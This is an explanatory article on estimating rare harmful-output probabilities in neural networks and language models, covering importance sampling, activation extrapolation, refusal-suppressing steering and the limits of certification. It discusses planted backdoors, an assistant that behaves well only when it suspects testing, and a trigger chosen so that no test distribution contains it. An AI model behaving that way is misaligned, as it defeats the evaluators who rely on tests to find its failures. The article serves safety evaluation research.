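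A network's maker can also plant failures that no feasible amount of testing will find, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### The case for looking inside the network

Splitting and plain sampling both estimate the probability of failure as zero unless they find a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate this probability from the network's internal calculations, without finding an input that fails. Its main example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. Testers might find no input that leads to such a suggestion, but users would then send far more inputs than the testers tried.

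An assistant that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be especially hard to catch. It should still occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of causing harm on test inputs would be tiny but above zero. A harmless assistant's probability would be far lower, because it is very unlikely to produce a working plan for a catastrophe by accident. The Alignment Research Center therefore argues that even a rough estimate of this probability could distinguish the two.

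*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the same organisation, gives an example of how many samples this could save. Suppose an output is harmful only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the harm directly would take about 10¹⁸. If the conditions are not independent, the probability of harm could be as high as 10⁻⁶.

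### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both approaches on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, which read tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token in their vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. In these tests the model always chose the token with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often it would choose a particular token when given strings of 21 to 34 random tokens in eight styles, such as Python code and Spanish text.

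Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to measure the probabilities of the target tokens, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would rarely have produced the target.

For importance sampling, Wu and Hilton drew inputs from a new distribution that made the target more common. They counted each hit as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) and q(x) are the input's probabilities under the original and new distributions. One version adjusted the probability of each token separately, using the gradient of the target's score. The other took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the target's score. This version can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

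Activation extrapolation doesn't need hits. It runs the network on ordinary inputs and records the activations, the internal values from which the network computes its final scores. The better version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these for which the target would have the highest score. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

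Importance sampling did best. Its random-walk version did better on the larger models and its token-by-token version on the smaller ones. The method that combines activation parts came next, and the normal-distribution method barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. Both approaches beat plain sampling. However, before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton corrected them with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester investigating an unknown failure would not usually have such probabilities.

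Importance sampling may have won partly because it was possible to find inputs that produced these targets. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the contrasting example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

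*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses Wu and Hilton's setting, points out that uncorrelated parts of the activations need not be independent. Language model activations contain extreme values, and assuming independence mainly leads to overestimates for rare events.

### Whether good estimates are possible

Sceptics doubt that this approach can ever work for realistic failures. Whether three rare conditions occur together often depends on the world that produces the inputs, and the network's weights may contain no information about it. Complex outputs are another obstacle. If a chatbot receives ten random dictionary words and writes at least a hundred words in reply, countless different word sequences could lead to a particular threat at the end, and it is hard to see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the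 web, the probability of the threat also depends on what it finds there.

A system that deliberately waits for a signal before misbehaving could choose one that no test distribution is likely to contain, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The probability that test inputs would contain these factors is practically zero, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on those inputs would be practically zero.

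Defenders reply that the estimate only has to reflect what the network has learned. If a network relies on a correlation between conditions, its weights should contain some trace of it. An estimate that meets this standard might expose a system that is planning harm, but it wouldn't predict accidental failures whose frequency the network has never learned. It is also unclear what it means for a network to "know" a probability. *ARC's research agenda*, a recent assessment of the center's programme, lists handling real-world inputs as one of its five parts.

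The center's best experimental evidence comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method calculates the mean, covariance and some higher-order statistics of the activations, one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network.

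For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples. Plain sampling would take about six million runs to reach that precision. The method works less well on deeper networks. At estimating average outputs, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

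These results counter the claim that sampling is always the best available method, but they do not resolve the objections about realistic failures. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not account for, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. They conjecture that analysing the weights can always match sampling if the analyst also knows how training or some other process selected those weights. A maker who had planted a failure would have reason to withhold that information.

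### Rare outputs of current language models

Most language models choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they compared the answer formed by taking the most likely token at each step with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

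| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They used importance sampling on the outputs to estimate these rates with fewer answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a fixed vector that makes refusal less likely. They then sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blended the two models or switched back to the original after the first few tokens.

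With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers are enough for harm rates around 10⁻⁴. The comparison is weak at that rate, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average and often none. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harm, so the comparison over-represents requests where plain sampling happened to find some.

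In a 2026 follow-up on the model Qwen 3 4B, Pernice and Aranguri report a way to reduce the sampling needed even further. They blend the model's token scores with those of a version that no longer refuses requests, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. For example, if a blend that is 80% original complies 10% of the time and one that is 90% original complies 1% of the time, the estimate for the original is 0.1%.

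This took up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and also beat importance sampling. But the test measured only how well each method separated requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did, and a method can do this well while getting every rate wrong. The importance sampling also drew directly from the non-refusing model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to improve theirs. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

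Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate much lower probabilities by retraining a copy of the model to make the rare event common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. Most of the events they study are a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The true probability of such an event is relatively easy to calculate, because the model assigns the token a probability at every step, even when it outputs another.

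For GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, they estimated events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ using 128 texts per event. On average across events, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method took less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including retraining. It did less well when the event was that three given words all appear in any order. It then used more computation than plain sampling in four of five cases and about 1/11 as much in the fifth. Real harms, such as an AI agent deleting a company's data, are likely to be more complicated than these three-word events.

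### Why these estimates are not certificates

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A with probability 10⁻⁹ and B with probability 10⁻⁶. An altered copy produces A in 10% of its answers but B only once in a billion. A sample of 1,000 answers from the copy would contain about 100 cases of A, all with the same weight of 10⁻⁸, and almost certainly none of B. The estimate would be close to 10⁻⁹, about a thousand times too low, and repeating the experiment would give nearly the same result. Yang and colleagues also warn that researchers cannot be sure from the observed weights that the sample has missed no failures.

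The zero-failure rule can still provide a certificate for a language model if the tester draws requests at random from real use and samples one answer to each. But 4,606 harmless answers only put the harm rate below 0.1%, and at a billion requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a million harmful answers daily. The certificate is also valid only if the judge, whether a person or a model, recognises every harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

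Local checks are hard to apply to text. A photograph usually keeps its meaning when every colour value changes slightly, so a radius in pixel values is a reasonable definition of a neighbourhood. In text, adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Defining the neighbourhood by the number of changed tokens doesn't solve this problem, and it quickly produces too many cases to check. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token request has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 480 billion that differ in two.

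Rewording a request can also change the harm rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase. A bound for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another. A tester can sample paraphrases and bound the average harm rate over them, but the bound covers only the kinds of paraphrase that the chosen paraphrasing model tends to write.

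Angell and colleagues also used the measured rates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the rates for entirely new requests would be a harder test.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Importance sampling would provide a certificate if a tester could prove that an altered model is, say, at least a million times as likely as the original to give each possible harmful answer. If 4,606 random answers from the altered model were then all harmless, the tester could conclude at δ = 0.01 that the altered model's probability of harm is below 0.001 and the original's is below 10⁻⁹. The proof alone would limit the original's probability to at most one in a million, because the altered model's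 probability cannot exceed 1.

Such a proof would have to cover every harmful answer, including kinds that nobody has thought of. It would establish a global property of two networks, similar to the two-safety properties that TwoSafe verifies, but the models are far larger than any such tool can handle. Researchers could start with small controllers or single-token outputs, where a verifier might be able to complete the proof and an exact calculation could confirm the bound.

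For larger models, blind trials could show whether the estimates are at least dependable. One team would train models with many kinds of rare failure whose probabilities are known, and another would try to put an upper limit on each probability without knowing what the failures were. If the limits were correct for all of 461 randomly chosen models, we could conclude with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) that the method's error rate on models of that kind is below 1%. The result would not extend to a maker who hides failures in a way the first team had not tried. Yang and colleagues likewise call for tests with more realistic failures whose probabilities are known accurately.
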